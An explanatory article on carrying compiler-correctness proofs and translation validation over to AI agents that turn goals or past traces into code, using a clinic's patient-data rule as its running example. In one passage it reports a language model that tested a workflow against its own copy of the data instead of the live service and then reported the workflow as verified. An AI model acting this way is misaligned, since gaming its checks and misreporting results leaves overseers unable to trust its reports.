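# Preserving goal specifications when an AI compiles its own knowledge into code

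## From a goal to running code

A compiler is a program that translates other programs, usually from a language that people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. A translation error turns a correct program into an incorrect one, and nobody can find the fault by reading the original. Computer scientists have tried to rule out such errors by proof since 1967, when the first published proof covered only arithmetic expressions. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a much larger proof, checked by computer, that its main stages keep the meaning of every program they translate.

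AI agents now do something that resembles compiling. An agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts by calling other software. It can write a new program from a goal in ordinary words, a set of written instructions or a record of earlier work. The new program then does the job with little or no involvement from the model. What ensures that it still serves the goal? Compiler research answers part of that question exactly, but how far the answer applies depends on what the translator starts from and how it works.

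### One goal written three ways

In the United States, a clinic generally needs a contract with any outside firm that handles its patients' data. HHS, the federal health department, lists what such a contract must contain and offers sample terms. An agent that works for a clinic might therefore have this goal:

> Send patient data to an outside firm only after checking that an agreement is in force.

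The sentence adapts a rule from ECC's *HIPAA Compliance*, a public file of instructions for AI agents (HIPAA is the US health privacy law). *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same file to illustrate its compiler for such instructions.

Because the sentence is about the order of events, it also has a form that a computer can check against a log. Engineers who verify software have a catalogue of such forms. Dwyer and colleagues, who drew it up, collected more than 500 properties and could place over 90% of them under one of their patterns, according to *Events in Linear-Time Properties*. The clinic needs the pattern "S precedes P", for which Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the formula `!P W S`. The exclamation mark means "not". W, or "weak until", means that the left side holds until the right side comes true, or forever if it never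 does. For the clinic this becomes:

```
!send W valid
```

Here `send` means that the agent sends data, and `valid` means that a check returns "valid". A run meets the condition if the agent checks, gets "valid" and then sends the data, or if it never sends anything. If the agent gets only "expired" and sends the data anyway, the run breaks the condition.

The formula has a weakness that is easy to miss in the English. One valid answer satisfies it for good, so an agent could check in January and send in June. Under the sample terms from HHS an agreement has an end date, and the clinic can terminate it sooner if the firm violates a material term, so January's answer may be false by June. A longer pattern from the same catalogue closes most of the gap:

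```
always (open & !close -> (!send W (valid | close)))
```

With `open` and `close` marking the start and end of a request to send data, nothing may go out within a request before a fresh valid answer. (This assumes that data goes out only during a request.)

The goal can also take the form of a procedure:

```
request = read_request()
status = registry.lookup(request.firm)
if status == "valid":
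    send(request.data, request.firm)
else: report("blocked")
```

Each run handles one request and looks up the firm's status afresh, so the procedure meets both formulas.

### The vocabulary of compiler proofs

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What a translator takes in | The five lines above |
| Target | What a translator puts out | The processor instructions made from those five lines |
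| Semantics | A precise account of what every program in a language does when run | "If the comparison after `if` is false, go to `else`" |
| Observable behaviour | What the outside world can see of a run: inputs, outputs, and whether it ends, runs forever or fails | Read a request, look up the firm, receive "valid", send, end |
| Specification | A formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable | `!send W valid` |
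| Proof assistant | Software, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof | Rocq rejects a proof about the five lines that leaves out the `else` branch |
| Miscompilation | A translation whose target behaves in a way the source does not allow | The target sends the data although the lookup returned "expired" |

Commercial compilers sometimes miscompile code. The CompCert manual quotes the makers of the Nullstone test suite, who reported in 1995 that twelve of the twenty commercial compilers they had evaluated had defects in integer division.

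A translation can preserve a program's specification without preserving its behaviour. In an example from *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009), the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the target program prints 11. Both meet the specification, but they behave differently. Leroy aims for the stricter standard, under which the target may do only what the source could have done. For a source that never goes wrong, this preserves every specification the source meets, including ones that nobody has written down yet. A proof tied to one specification may need redoing whenever that specification changes.

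### A wrong translation that passes its test

Suppose a translator takes in the clinic's five lines and puts out this:

```
agreements = {"Northlab": "valid", "Medstat": "none"}
request = read_request()
if agreements[request.firm] == "valid":
    send(request.data, request.firm)
else: report("blocked")
```

The translator has copied the registry's contents into the program. A tester tries Northlab, which has an agreement, and Medstat, which has none. The program correctly sends the data to Northlab and blocks Medstat. In June, Northlab's agreement ends and a clerk updates the registry. The source would now block Northlab, but the program keeps sending it data because its copy of the registry is out of date.

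The tester compared only whether data went out, and more tests of this sort on the same day would have passed too. Comparing the complete observable behaviours of the source and target would have exposed the fault on the first run, because the source contacts the registry and the target never does.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. A language model turned records of an agent's past work into workflows that run largely by themselves. One task was to follow certain artists on a music service. In an early attempt, the model rebuilt the artists it had seen in the records, tested its workflow against that copy instead of the live service, and reported the workflow as verified. The researchers then added a rule to the model's instructions that any value an operation returns must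 come from the live system.

### From intention to effect

The clinic's goal passes through six stages before anything happens to a patient's record:

intention → specification → source procedure → target code → machine → effect in the world

A fault at any one of the five arrows can defeat the goal, however sound the other four are.

Nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention, because the intention is in people's heads and has no formal statement. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Short requests are also often ambiguous. For example, "remove duplicates" could turn the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. The clinic's two formulas come from the same kind of ambiguity. A lawyer might want a third formula, under which the agreement must stay in force for as long as the firm holds the data.

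It is possible to prove that the source procedure meets the specification, but the compiler doesn't do this. Someone has to show, by hand or with a verification tool, that every path through the five lines satisfies the formula. Here that takes a minute, because only one path reaches `send`, and it goes through the lookup and the comparison.

Compiler proofs cover the step from source code to target code. Leroy worked on this step because engineers who build safety-critical software almost always apply formal methods to the source, and a compiler bug can invalidate everything they have established. With such a proof, a specification that holds for the source also holds for the target.

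The target still needs a processor, an operating system and the tools that assemble the final executable file. Even CompCert's proof does not cover assembling and linking, which outside programs carry out.

The code also depends on the registry being accurate, since `registry.lookup` returns whatever a clerk last entered. If Northlab's agreement ended this morning and the entry is out of date, the five lines run exactly as written and send the data to a firm with no agreement. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, holds that for requirements the environment is "the only thing" that counts, and the clinic's goal fits that view, since it concerns contracts and patients. The five lines also rely on someone having recognised the data as patient data. Dantanarayana and colleagues leave that judgment to a language model in their version of the example, and they point out that enforcing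 the check before transmission does not guarantee that the judgment is correct.

### Three kinds of translator

A rule-based compiler such as CompCert applies the same rules to every program in a language with a defined semantics, so one proof can cover all of its translations.

A rule-based agent can also compile its own reasoning. Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, works out a result step by step, then builds a new rule from those steps. In similar situations, it uses the rule instead of repeating the reasoning. If such an agent at the clinic has reasoned that Northlab may receive data because its agreement is valid, whether the new rule keeps the condition about the agreement depends on which facts the agent recorded that it used. The translation follows fixed rules, as in a compiler, but its source is a single episode of reasoning, which may be a poor guide to the next case.

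A learned translator is a trained model that produces the target. It can start from English prose or a log of past actions, and it has no list of translation rules that anyone could prove correct. Its output can also differ between attempts. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same records of the artist task three times, they got workflows of 20, 15 and 19 steps, and all three solved the ten test cases. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

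Variation is a smaller problem than English's lack of semantics, in the sense of the table above, because a checker could examine each output separately. Without semantics, "the target does only what the source allows" is not yet a statement anyone could prove. CompCert's developers had the same problem with the C preprocessor, which expands abbreviations in a program's text before compilation. The preprocessor has no mathematical specification, so they found it "impossible to state, let alone prove, a correctness theorem" about it and left it out of the proof.

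Some systems combine the methods. In SIGIL a model translates the English into an intermediate form, and fixed rules turn that form into code.

### Why an agent compiles at all

An agent that could reread the clinic's sentence for every request still has reasons to write a program instead, since a program is cheaper, faster and more repeatable. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of sorting a list, which costs far more when a model writes out the answer than when a sorting program runs. Anthropic also hopes that agents will eventually write and revise such reusable procedures on their own.

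The savings are large when a task recurs. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested their workflows in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, on 30 new cases of three tasks: following artists, moving an alarm and deleting old songs.

| | Agent | Compiled workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Median cost per run | $0.002276 | $0.000023 |
| Median time per run | 46 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

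Compiling took three to five minutes and broke even after 31 to 50 runs, depending on the task. Trooskens and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On a test of choosing and calling software functions, their one-off compilation used 9,600 tokens and broke even after about 17 transactions. After 1,000 transactions, their approach had used 1/57 as many tokens as calling a model for each one. The agent still uses fewer resources for a task that comes up only a few times.

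Repeatability matters most for a goal like the clinic's. Dantanarayana and colleagues describe how a model that reads instructions at every run may skip a step, take steps in the wrong order or continue past a stopping point. Fixed code that contains the check performs it every time. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) rates work that agents orchestrate as about 50% deterministic, using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens a task, and fixed code as 100% deterministic, using no tokens.

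Fixed code also repeats any error it contains. When García-Carrasco and colleagues gave their compiler a single record of past work, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 new cases and the song workflow solved 2 of 10. The compiler had been given only one alarm label, one direction and one way of comparing years, and it hard-coded all three. With three records, both workflows solved all ten cases. This was a fairly easy test, because the new cases had different users and data, but every instruction in them appeared in the full set of records.

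## What a proof of semantic preservation establishes

A proof of semantic preservation covers every run of every program that the compiler accepts, whereas tests of a compiled workflow cover only the cases that someone tries. The proof for a compiler with only three rules fits on a page.

### A compiler small enough to prove by hand

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) contains the first compiler proof, for a source language with constants, variables and sums. Teachers now set a variant as an exercise, with a stack machine as the target. The version below adapts one that Blazy uses in a course (*Verified compilation*, 2023). It replaces addition with subtraction because the order of the operands matters in subtraction.

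An expression is a constant such as 2, a variable such as x, or a subtraction a − b, where a and b are themselves expressions. The semantics of the source language is a function `value`, in which s records what each variable currently holds:

```
value(s, n)     = n
value(s, x)     = s(x)
value(s, a - b) = value(s, a) - value(s, b)
```

A stack machine keeps its intermediate results in a pile and works at the top of it. This one has three instructions. `push n` puts the number n on top, and `load x` puts the current value of x on top. `sub` removes the top two numbers, subtracts the upper one from the lower one and puts the result on top. The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression:

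```
compile(n)     = push n
compile(x)     = load x
compile(a - b) = compile(a); compile(b); sub
```

From x − 2 it produces `load x; push 2; sub`. If x is 7, the machine runs as follows:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| `load x` | 7 |
| `push 2` | 2, 7 |
| `sub` | 5 |

The theorem is that for every expression a, every s and every stack, running `compile(a)` puts `value(s, a)` on top of the stack and leaves everything beneath it unchanged.

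Blazy proves the theorem for any initial stack, which includes the empty stack that a program starts with. A proof that covered only the empty stack would fail at the code for b, because the value of a is already on the stack when the machine starts on that code.

The proof goes by induction on the expression. It establishes the theorem for constants and variables, and then for a − b, assuming the theorem holds for the smaller expressions a and b. Every expression consists of constants and variables joined by finitely many minus signs, so the theorem holds for every expression.

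For a constant n, the code is `push n`. It puts n on top, and n is the value of the expression.

For a variable x, the code is `load x`. It puts s(x) on top, which is again the value.

For a subtraction a − b, the machine first runs `compile(a)`, which by assumption puts `value(s, a)` on the stack. It then runs `compile(b)`. The assumption about b holds for every stack, including this taller one, so `value(s, b)` is now on top of `value(s, a)`. Finally, `sub` replaces both numbers with `value(s, a) - value(s, b)`, which is the value of a − b. This completes the proof.

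Now suppose that a programmer swaps the operands by mistake:

```
compile(a - b) = compile(b); compile(a); sub
```

For x − 2 with x = 7, the machine pushes 2, loads 7 on top of it and computes 2 − 7 = −5. The proof's cases for constants and variables still hold. In the subtraction case, `value(s, a)` is now on top when `sub` runs, so the result is `value(s, b) - value(s, a)`. The theorem requires `value(s, a) - value(s, b)`, and the two are equal only if a and b have the same value, so this step can't be completed. A test with x = 2 would not have revealed the error, because the machine would have returned the correct answer, 0.

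The 1967 target machine had an accumulator, where all additions took place, and numbered registers for storage. It had no stack, although later accounts, including CompCert's manual, describe it as a stack machine. McCarthy and Painter therefore also had to show that the code for an expression never changes a register below a certain number, since it might otherwise overwrite a variable or an intermediate result. They assumed that the plus sign stands for the same operation in both languages. On a real processor, numbers have a fixed size, so the proof of a realistic compiler also has to define machine arithmetic exactly.

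Their long-term aim was to have computers check such proofs. Researchers did this for the arithmetic compiler in 1972, with an early proof assistant.

### Four definitions of preservation

A definition of preservation has to cover more than the value of an arithmetic expression. The clinic's program reads requests, contacts a registry and sends data. Other programs run forever or crash, and some languages allow a single program to behave in several ways.

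Leroy writes S ⇓ B for "program S has behaviour B", meaning that B is one of the things S can do. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation to which its language gives no meaning, such as a division by zero, and a program that cannot go wrong is safe. With S for the source and T for the target, four definitions run from strict to lenient:

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | For every B, S ⇓ B if and only if T ⇓ B |
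| Backward simulation, or refinement | For every B, if T ⇓ B then S ⇓ B |
| Backward simulation for safe sources | If S is safe, then for every B, if T ⇓ B then S ⇓ B |
| Preservation of a specification | If every behaviour of S meets the specification, so does every behaviour of T |

Bisimulation is too strict for C, which does not fix the order of some calculations. In an example from Blazy, x starts at 0, `f()` adds 1 to x and returns it, and `g()` subtracts 1 from x and returns it. The expression `f() + g()` gives 1 if `f` runs first and −1 if `g` runs first. C allows both orders, but a compiler picks one, so the target program has one behaviour where the source has two. Refinement permits this because the target does only what the source could have done.

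Plain backward simulation is also too strict. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler deletes the division. The source goes wrong and the target does not, so the target has a behaviour that the source lacks. The restriction to safe sources removes the problem because it exempts programs that can go wrong.

The translation from printing 7 to printing 11 meets only the last definition. So does a translation that turns the clinic's five lines into a program that reports "blocked" for every request. That program satisfies both of the clinic's formulas because it never sends anything, but it is useless. Backward simulation for safe sources rules out this translation because the source sends the data when the registry returns "valid", so the target must send it too.

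### Why proofs run from source to target

To prove backward simulation directly, one starts with a run of the target and finds a run of the source that accounts for it. This is awkward because the target passes through states that match nothing in the source. When x is 7, the machine has 2 and 7 on its stack partway through `load x; push 2; sub`, but the source semantics goes from x − 2 to 5 without any such state.

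People who verify compilers usually prove the other direction, called forward simulation, which states that if S ⇓ B then T ⇓ B. It is easier to prove because the proof can follow the execution of the source, as the stack-machine proof followed the structure of the expression.

Forward simulation alone is too weak, because it only requires that the target can do everything the source can. A target that chooses at random between following the clinic's procedure and sending the data unchecked meets that requirement, even though the source never sends the data unchecked.

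If the target is deterministic, meaning that it has only one behaviour, this cannot happen. Blazy's argument starts with any behaviour B of the target. The source has some behaviour B′, which by forward simulation is also a behaviour of the target. The target has only one, so B and B′ are the same, and B is a behaviour of the source. For safe sources, the argument needs forward simulation only for behaviours that do not go wrong.

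Leroy's condition for this is that the target is deterministic and its inputs depend only on its earlier outputs. The clinic's registry changes from day to day, but the argument still holds because it applies to each run separately, and each run uses the registry in one particular state.

Leroy compares the source and target programs step by step, because induction on the structure of the source is not enough for programs that can run forever. The proof starts by defining when a source state and a target state match. It must then show that initial states match, that final states match final states, and that whenever the source takes a step from a matching state, the target can take steps with the same inputs and outputs to reach a state that matches the source's new one.

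Most of the ingenuity goes into defining a match. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* works through the pass that assigns a program's temporary variables to the processor's few registers. Leroy requires a variable to equal its assigned register only when the program may still use the variable's current value. If every variable had to equal its register, two variables could hardly ever share one, and the purpose of the pass is to let them share. Once a match is defined this way, the rest of the proof is routine.

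Deleted instructions cause another difficulty because a source step may then correspond to no target step. If the proof allowed this without restriction, it would also hold for a compiler that turns an endless empty loop into a program that stops at once, because the source and target states would still match after every source step. To rule this out, Blazy attaches a natural number to every source state and requires it to decrease whenever the source takes a step and the target takes none. The number cannot decrease forever, so if the source runs forever, the target must as well.

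### Joining the passes

Compilers usually work in passes, each of which translates a program into a slightly lower-level language or improves it within the same language. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into T. If T does only what I could do, and I does only what S could do, then T does only what S could do. Proofs of separate passes therefore combine into a proof of the whole compiler, provided every intermediate language has a formal semantics. If any pass reports an error, the whole compiler reports one and produces no target.

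Forward simulations combine in the same way, so only the last language in the chain has to be deterministic. In CompCert, the last language is assembly, a readable form of the processor's instructions.

C needs an extra step at the start. C allows `f()` and `g()` to be called in either order in `f() + g()`, so the expression can have two answers. A forward simulation from C would fail here because the compiled code cannot produce both. In CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the proof script that joins the passes, the chain of forward simulations therefore starts from a version of C with a fixed order of evaluation. Because the assembly code is deterministic, the whole chain can be turned into a backward simulation. A separate proof shows that C allows the fixed order.

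### Where the guarantee lapses

The C standard attaches no requirements at all to certain operations. This is undefined behaviour, and in CompCert's semantics a program that reaches it goes wrong. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* has an example with an array of two cells (AbsInt is the company that sells CompCert):

```
int t[2];
t[2] = 1;
```

C numbers the cells 0 and 1, so the second line writes outside the array. The target does not check for this. The write may land in unused memory, in which case the program ends normally. It may overwrite the address where the processor should continue, with unpredictable effects. Or the compiler may delete the write because nothing reads the array, which removes the error.

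None of these outcomes counts as a miscompilation. Backward simulation for safe sources constrains the target program only if the source program cannot go wrong. Blazy gives two reasons for allowing the compiler this freedom. Someone may have established by analysis that the program never goes wrong, and the C standard makes the programmer responsible for avoiding such errors anyway.

CompCert's theorem is somewhat stronger, because it applies run by run. Each behaviour of the target either equals a behaviour of the source or improves on one that goes wrong. Improving on it means performing the same inputs and outputs up to the error and then continuing in any way. The guarantee therefore still holds for runs that never reach a faulty case. CompCert's *Module Complements* also proves that if every run of the source begins with a certain sequence of inputs and outputs, so does every run of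 the target, even if the source goes wrong afterwards.

For a goal like the clinic's, what the program does after the error may matter most. Suppose someone writes the five lines in C and adds a log, for which the program copies the firm's name into a 20-character array between the lookup and the comparison. A request arrives from a firm with a longer name and an expired agreement. If `status` lies next to the array in memory, the end of the name overwrites it, and a name with the right ending would replace "expired" with "valid". The compiled program then sends the data. This does not violate the compiler's guarantee, because in the source semantics the run went wrong at the copy.

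### CompCert's proof

CompCert takes a C program through eight intermediate languages on its way to assembly language:

| Translation | Main change |
|---|---|
| C to Clight | Takes side effects out of expressions and fixes their order |
| Clight to C#minor | Makes explicit everything that depended on types |
| C#minor to Cminor | Reserves memory for variables whose addresses the program uses |
| Cminor to CminorSel | Selects operations that the processor offers |
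| CminorSel to RTL | Breaks the program into a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL to LTL | Assigns temporary variables to registers |
| LTL to Linear | Arranges the graph as a list |
| Linear to Mach | Lays out the memory that each function call needs |
| Mach to Asm | Produces assembly instructions |

Most of the optimisations work on RTL. They include replacing calculations whose results are already known and removing redundant ones. Including these optimisations, the chain in the proof script has 21 links, although the manual groups them into 15 passes. Six links are optional. If the user switches one off, the program passes through unchanged, and the proof for that link is that every program simulates itself.

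In ordinary notation, CompCert's main theorem is:

```
for all programs p and t:
  if compile(p) = OK(t)
  then t is a backward simulation of p
```

Backward simulation here has the run-by-run form, with improvement allowed after an error. The theorem covers only successful compilations, so, as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. Ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

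Leroy's 2009 version of the compiler had 42,000 lines of Coq and took about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the semantics of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. AbsInt puts a later version at 100,000 lines and six person-years.

Such effort may become less common. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a new programming language and proves the compiler correct automatically, without hints written to guide the proof. The tool relies on e-graphs, a data structure for exploring many equivalent ways of writing an expression.

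CompCert now accepts almost all of the 1999 and 2011 versions of standard C and produces code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. About 90% of its algorithms have proofs, including all optimisations and all code generation. The code it produces runs about 10% slower than code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, at GCC's first optimisation level, and about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code.

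That speed is useful in safety-critical work, where engineers have often turned optimisations off because they did not trust them. Blazy describes flight-control software that its makers had compiled without assigning variables to registers, so that they could trace every variable in the assembly code. With CompCert they could let variables share registers and still trace the ones that mattered, which accounted for most of the performance gain. MTU Friedrichshafen, an engine maker, had CompCert qualified in 2017 for a nuclear energy project, and AbsInt reports that it reduced development time and cost. The Technical University of Munich uses CompCert for flight-control and navigation algorithms.

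### From the theorem to the clinic's goal

Let G be a set of acceptable behaviours, none of which goes wrong. CompCert's theorem implies that if every behaviour of the source is in G, then every behaviour of the target is in G. G can represent a goal, although the theorem itself does not mention goals.

To see why, take any behaviour B of the target. By the theorem, the source has a behaviour B′ that either equals B or goes wrong. Every behaviour of the source is in G, and no behaviour in G goes wrong, so B′ equals B. Therefore B is in G. The machine-checked version of this argument in CompCert's files is five lines long.

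A behaviour is a complete run, so G can require things to happen as well as forbid them. For example, the clinic could require every run to end with either data sent or a report.

The formal corollary requires that nothing in G goes wrong, but the manual's informal version omits this condition. Without it, the program with the 20-character array would be a counterexample. When the agreement has expired and the name is too long, the source goes wrong before it sends anything, so that run satisfies `!send W valid`. Someone who checked only the formula could correctly conclude that every behaviour of the source satisfies it, but the target could still send the data. The goal therefore has to be "`!send W valid`, and the program never goes wrong".

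Makers of aircraft software can now use this kind of reasoning to obtain certification. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced that the compiler had been qualified for a new computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. This was the first time makers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, formal verification of the source code can replace some tests of the compiled code.

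The corollary depends on three things:

- The source needs a formal semantics. CompCert comes with an interpreter that follows its C semantics and can display all the behaviours of a program, so programmers can compare the formal meaning of a small program with what they had in mind.

- G has to concern observable behaviour. In CompCert this means calls to outside functions, accesses to memory that belongs to hardware devices, and whether and how the run ends. The clinic's formulas qualify if the registry lookup and `send` are calls to outside functions. "Compare the status before every sending" does not qualify, because the comparison happens inside the program and the compiler may remove it if the result is already certain. Running time is not observable in this sense, and secrecy is not a property of single runs, so goals about either need separate treatment.

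- Someone has to prove that the source meets G. For the part about never going wrong, AbsInt offers an analyser called Astrée. If it finds no possible runtime error in a program, the program has none, although it can also raise false alarms. In the program with the log, it would flag the copy into the 20-character array. The order of `valid` and `send` still needs its own proof.

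## Checking each translation instead of the translator

A proof like CompCert's covers one version of one compiler, so anyone who changes a pass has to redo the proof of that pass. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) warned that this discourages people from improving a compiler once they have verified it. The paper proposed leaving the compiler unproved and checking each translation it produces. After each run, a second program, the validator, compares the source with the target and accepts the target only if it can prove that the translation is correct.

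Pnueli and colleagues' own validator handled translations into C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continually to their surroundings. An analyser looked for a proof that the translation was correct and wrote it down, and a much smaller program checked that proof. If the analyser found no proof, it produced a counterexample, a run in which the target behaves differently from the source. They wanted the checker to be so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading it.

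### From two programs to a verdict

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built a validator for GCC. One of the examples, simplified here, is a loop that fills an array:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = g * i + 3
    i = i + 1
```

The compiler replaces the multiplication with a running total, which needs only an addition in each round:

```
i = 0
r = 3
while i < n:
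    a[i] = r
    i = i + 1
    r = r + g
```

The validator first looks for corresponding points in the two programs and for equations that link the variables there. Here it pairs the tops of the two loops and finds the equation r = g × i + 3. This is a match between states, as in CompCert's proof, but a validator has to find one for every pair of programs, whereas Leroy needed only one for each compiler pass.

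From the match, the validator generates conditions and tries to prove them:

| Condition | Proof |
|---|---|
| The equation holds when the loops start | i is 0 and r is 3, and 3 = g × 0 + 3 |
| Both loops continue or stop together | Both test whether i < n |
| Both loops write the same value | The source writes g × i + 3, which equals r |
| The equation still holds after a round | r + g = (g × i + 3) + g = g × (i + 1) + 3 |

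All four conditions hold, so by induction the programs agree for any number of rounds, and the validator accepts the target. If the compiler had started r at 0 by mistake, the first condition would have been 0 = 3, and the validator would have rejected the target.

The last condition also depends on g keeping its value. If i ran past the end of the array, a write to `a[i]` could overwrite g. GCC assumes this doesn't happen because such a write is undefined behaviour, and Necula's validator assumes the same. A validator generally needs to apply the same rules of algebra and of the language as the compiler, or it will reject correct translations.

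Necula's validator is 10,500 lines of code, about as long as one GCC pass. It checked the compilation of GCC itself, which has 5,909 functions, and of the Linux kernel. Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it. On two small programs known to trigger bugs in an older GCC, the validator caught both bugs. It also rejected some correct translations. These false alarms were very rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about one compiled function in ten.

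### A proved validator is as good as a proved compiler

A validator is a program too, and a bug in it could let a wrong translation through. Leroy therefore calls a validator verified only if it comes with a formal proof that, for all programs S and T, if `validate(S, T)` returns true, then T preserves the semantics of S. Such a validator can be wrapped around any compiler:

```
checked_compile(S):
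    T = compile(S)
    if compile reported an error: return error
    if validate(S, T): return T
    else: return error
```

Leroy proved that `checked_compile` satisfies the same theorem as a proved compiler: any target T it returns preserves the semantics of the source S. This follows because the function returns T only if `validate(S, T)` is true, and the validator is itself proved to return true only if T preserves the semantics of S.

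The argument does not depend on any property of `compile`. It would hold even if `compile` were full of bugs or produced its output at random, although the function would then return an error nearly every time. The approach saves work if the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler. It also combines with ordinary compiler proofs, because developers of a multi-pass compiler can choose for each pass whether to prove it correct or validate its results.

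### Untrusted code inside CompCert

CompCert's developers made this choice for assigning variables to registers. The compiler builds a graph with a point for every temporary variable and a line between any two that the program needs at the same time. It must then give each variable a register or a place in memory so that no two connected variables share a location. This is a graph colouring problem. Good solutions are hard to find, and the method Leroy chose was difficult to prove correct.

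In Leroy's 2009 version, unproved code finds the colouring. A small proved program then checks that variables joined by a line have different locations, that no variable occupies a register it conflicts with, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers go to registers of the right kind. Suppose lines join x to y and y to z. The checker accepts a colouring that puts x and z in register 1 and y in register 2. If a colouring puts both x and y in register 1, the checker rejects it and compilation stops. The check covers only the colouring, and the rest of the pass has a conventional proof that relies on this check.

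*Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) adds a pass to CompCert that copies the first iteration of a loop in front of the loop, so that later passes can move repeated calculations out of it. Untrusted code does the copying and supplies a map from each instruction in the new program to the original it copies. A checker that has been proved correct compares each instruction with its original and checks that the instructions that can follow it map to those that can follow the original.

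Monniaux and Six didn't have to prove anything about the code that finds and copies loops. They note that a bug there could make the compiled program slower, but never incorrect. The same checker covers other changes that only duplicate code. By comparison, CompCert's inlining pass, which replaces function calls with the function's body, has about 560 lines of code and a conventional proof of about 2,100 lines.

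### Overflow in 8-bit arithmetic

Whether a translation is correct can depend on a promise in the source. For example, a translator might simplify (x × 2) ÷ 2 to x, where x is an 8-bit unsigned number. Such numbers run from 0 to 255, and a larger result wraps around, so the processor keeps only the remainder after division by 256. When x is 200, doubling gives 400, which wraps to 144, and the source returns half of that, 72. The target returns 200, so the simplification is wrong.

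A validator could find this out with one question: is there an x from 0 to 255 for which the following holds?

```
((2 * x) mod 256) / 2 != x
```

The answer is yes for every x from 128 upwards, and any of them serves as a counterexample.

LLVM, a compiler framework used for C, C++, Rust and Swift among others, lets the source declare that a multiplication won't overflow. If it overflows anyway, the result is "poison", a marker for a value without meaning that spreads to the calculations that use it. LLVM also has a stronger form of undefined behaviour for operations such as division by zero, after which the program may do anything. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement for these cases. For every input:

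- If the source has the stronger form of undefined behaviour, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value or poison, but must not trigger the stronger form.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value.

With the declaration, the simplification is correct:

| x | Source without the declaration | Source with the declaration | Target |
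|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 72 | poison | 200 |

The validator's question now has the extra condition 2 × x ≤ 255, and no x meets all the conditions together, so the validator accepts the translation without checking whether the declaration is true. Compilers often add such declarations themselves, based on the source language's rules, so that later passes can rely on them.

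### Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM's intermediate language, where most of LLVM's optimisations take place. Alive2 turns the source and target into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. It splits the refinement check into simpler questions, including whether any input can make the target have undefined behaviour where the source has none, return poison where the source does not, return a different ordinary value, or leave different contents in memory. If Z3 finds such an input, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample.

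Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* illustrates the check with a source that returns x ÷ y and a target that does the same, except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. Alive2 accepts this translation because division by zero has no meaning in the source. It rejects the reverse translation because an optimisation may make a program more defined but not less.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite. LLVM passed these tests, but many of them only check that the output contains an expected instruction. Alive2 compares the meaning of the code before and after optimization. The team used it to find and report 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication.

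One of the bugs was in the addition of four signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127. The source added a, b, c and d in order and declared that no step would overflow. To use fewer instructions, LLVM computed a + c and b + d and then added the results, with the same declaration on each step. Suppose a and c are 100, and b and d are −100. The source's running total is 0, then 100, then 0, so it never overflows. In the target, a + c is 200, which overflows, so the target returns poison instead of 0. The fix dropped the declarations from the target, so the sums wrap around and still add up to 0.

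Other bugs arose because the meaning of the language was unclear. LLVM's manual was vague about how poison affects the instruction that chooses between two values. It allowed at least five readings, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones, which caused miscompilations. Work on Alive2 led to eight corrections to the manual.

Alive2 has three main limits:

- **Time.** Lopes and colleagues compiled the database program SQLite, which gave about 12,200 pairs of functions that an optimisation had changed. Alive2 proved 2,314 pairs correct and 38 incorrect. It ran out of time on 2,102, with a limit of one minute per question, and 7,543 contained features that it did not support in 2021. On a set of five programs including SQLite, five minutes instead of one raised the number of pairs proved correct by less than 5%.

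- **Fixed widths.** Each check covers numbers of one size, but a rule can be right for one size and wrong for another. Replacing (x × 8) × 2 by 0 is correct for 4-bit numbers, because every multiple of 16 wraps to 0. For 8-bit numbers it fails at x = 1, where the answer is 16.

- **Loops.** Alive2 replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores longer runs. The team tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random, and it found 29. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop.

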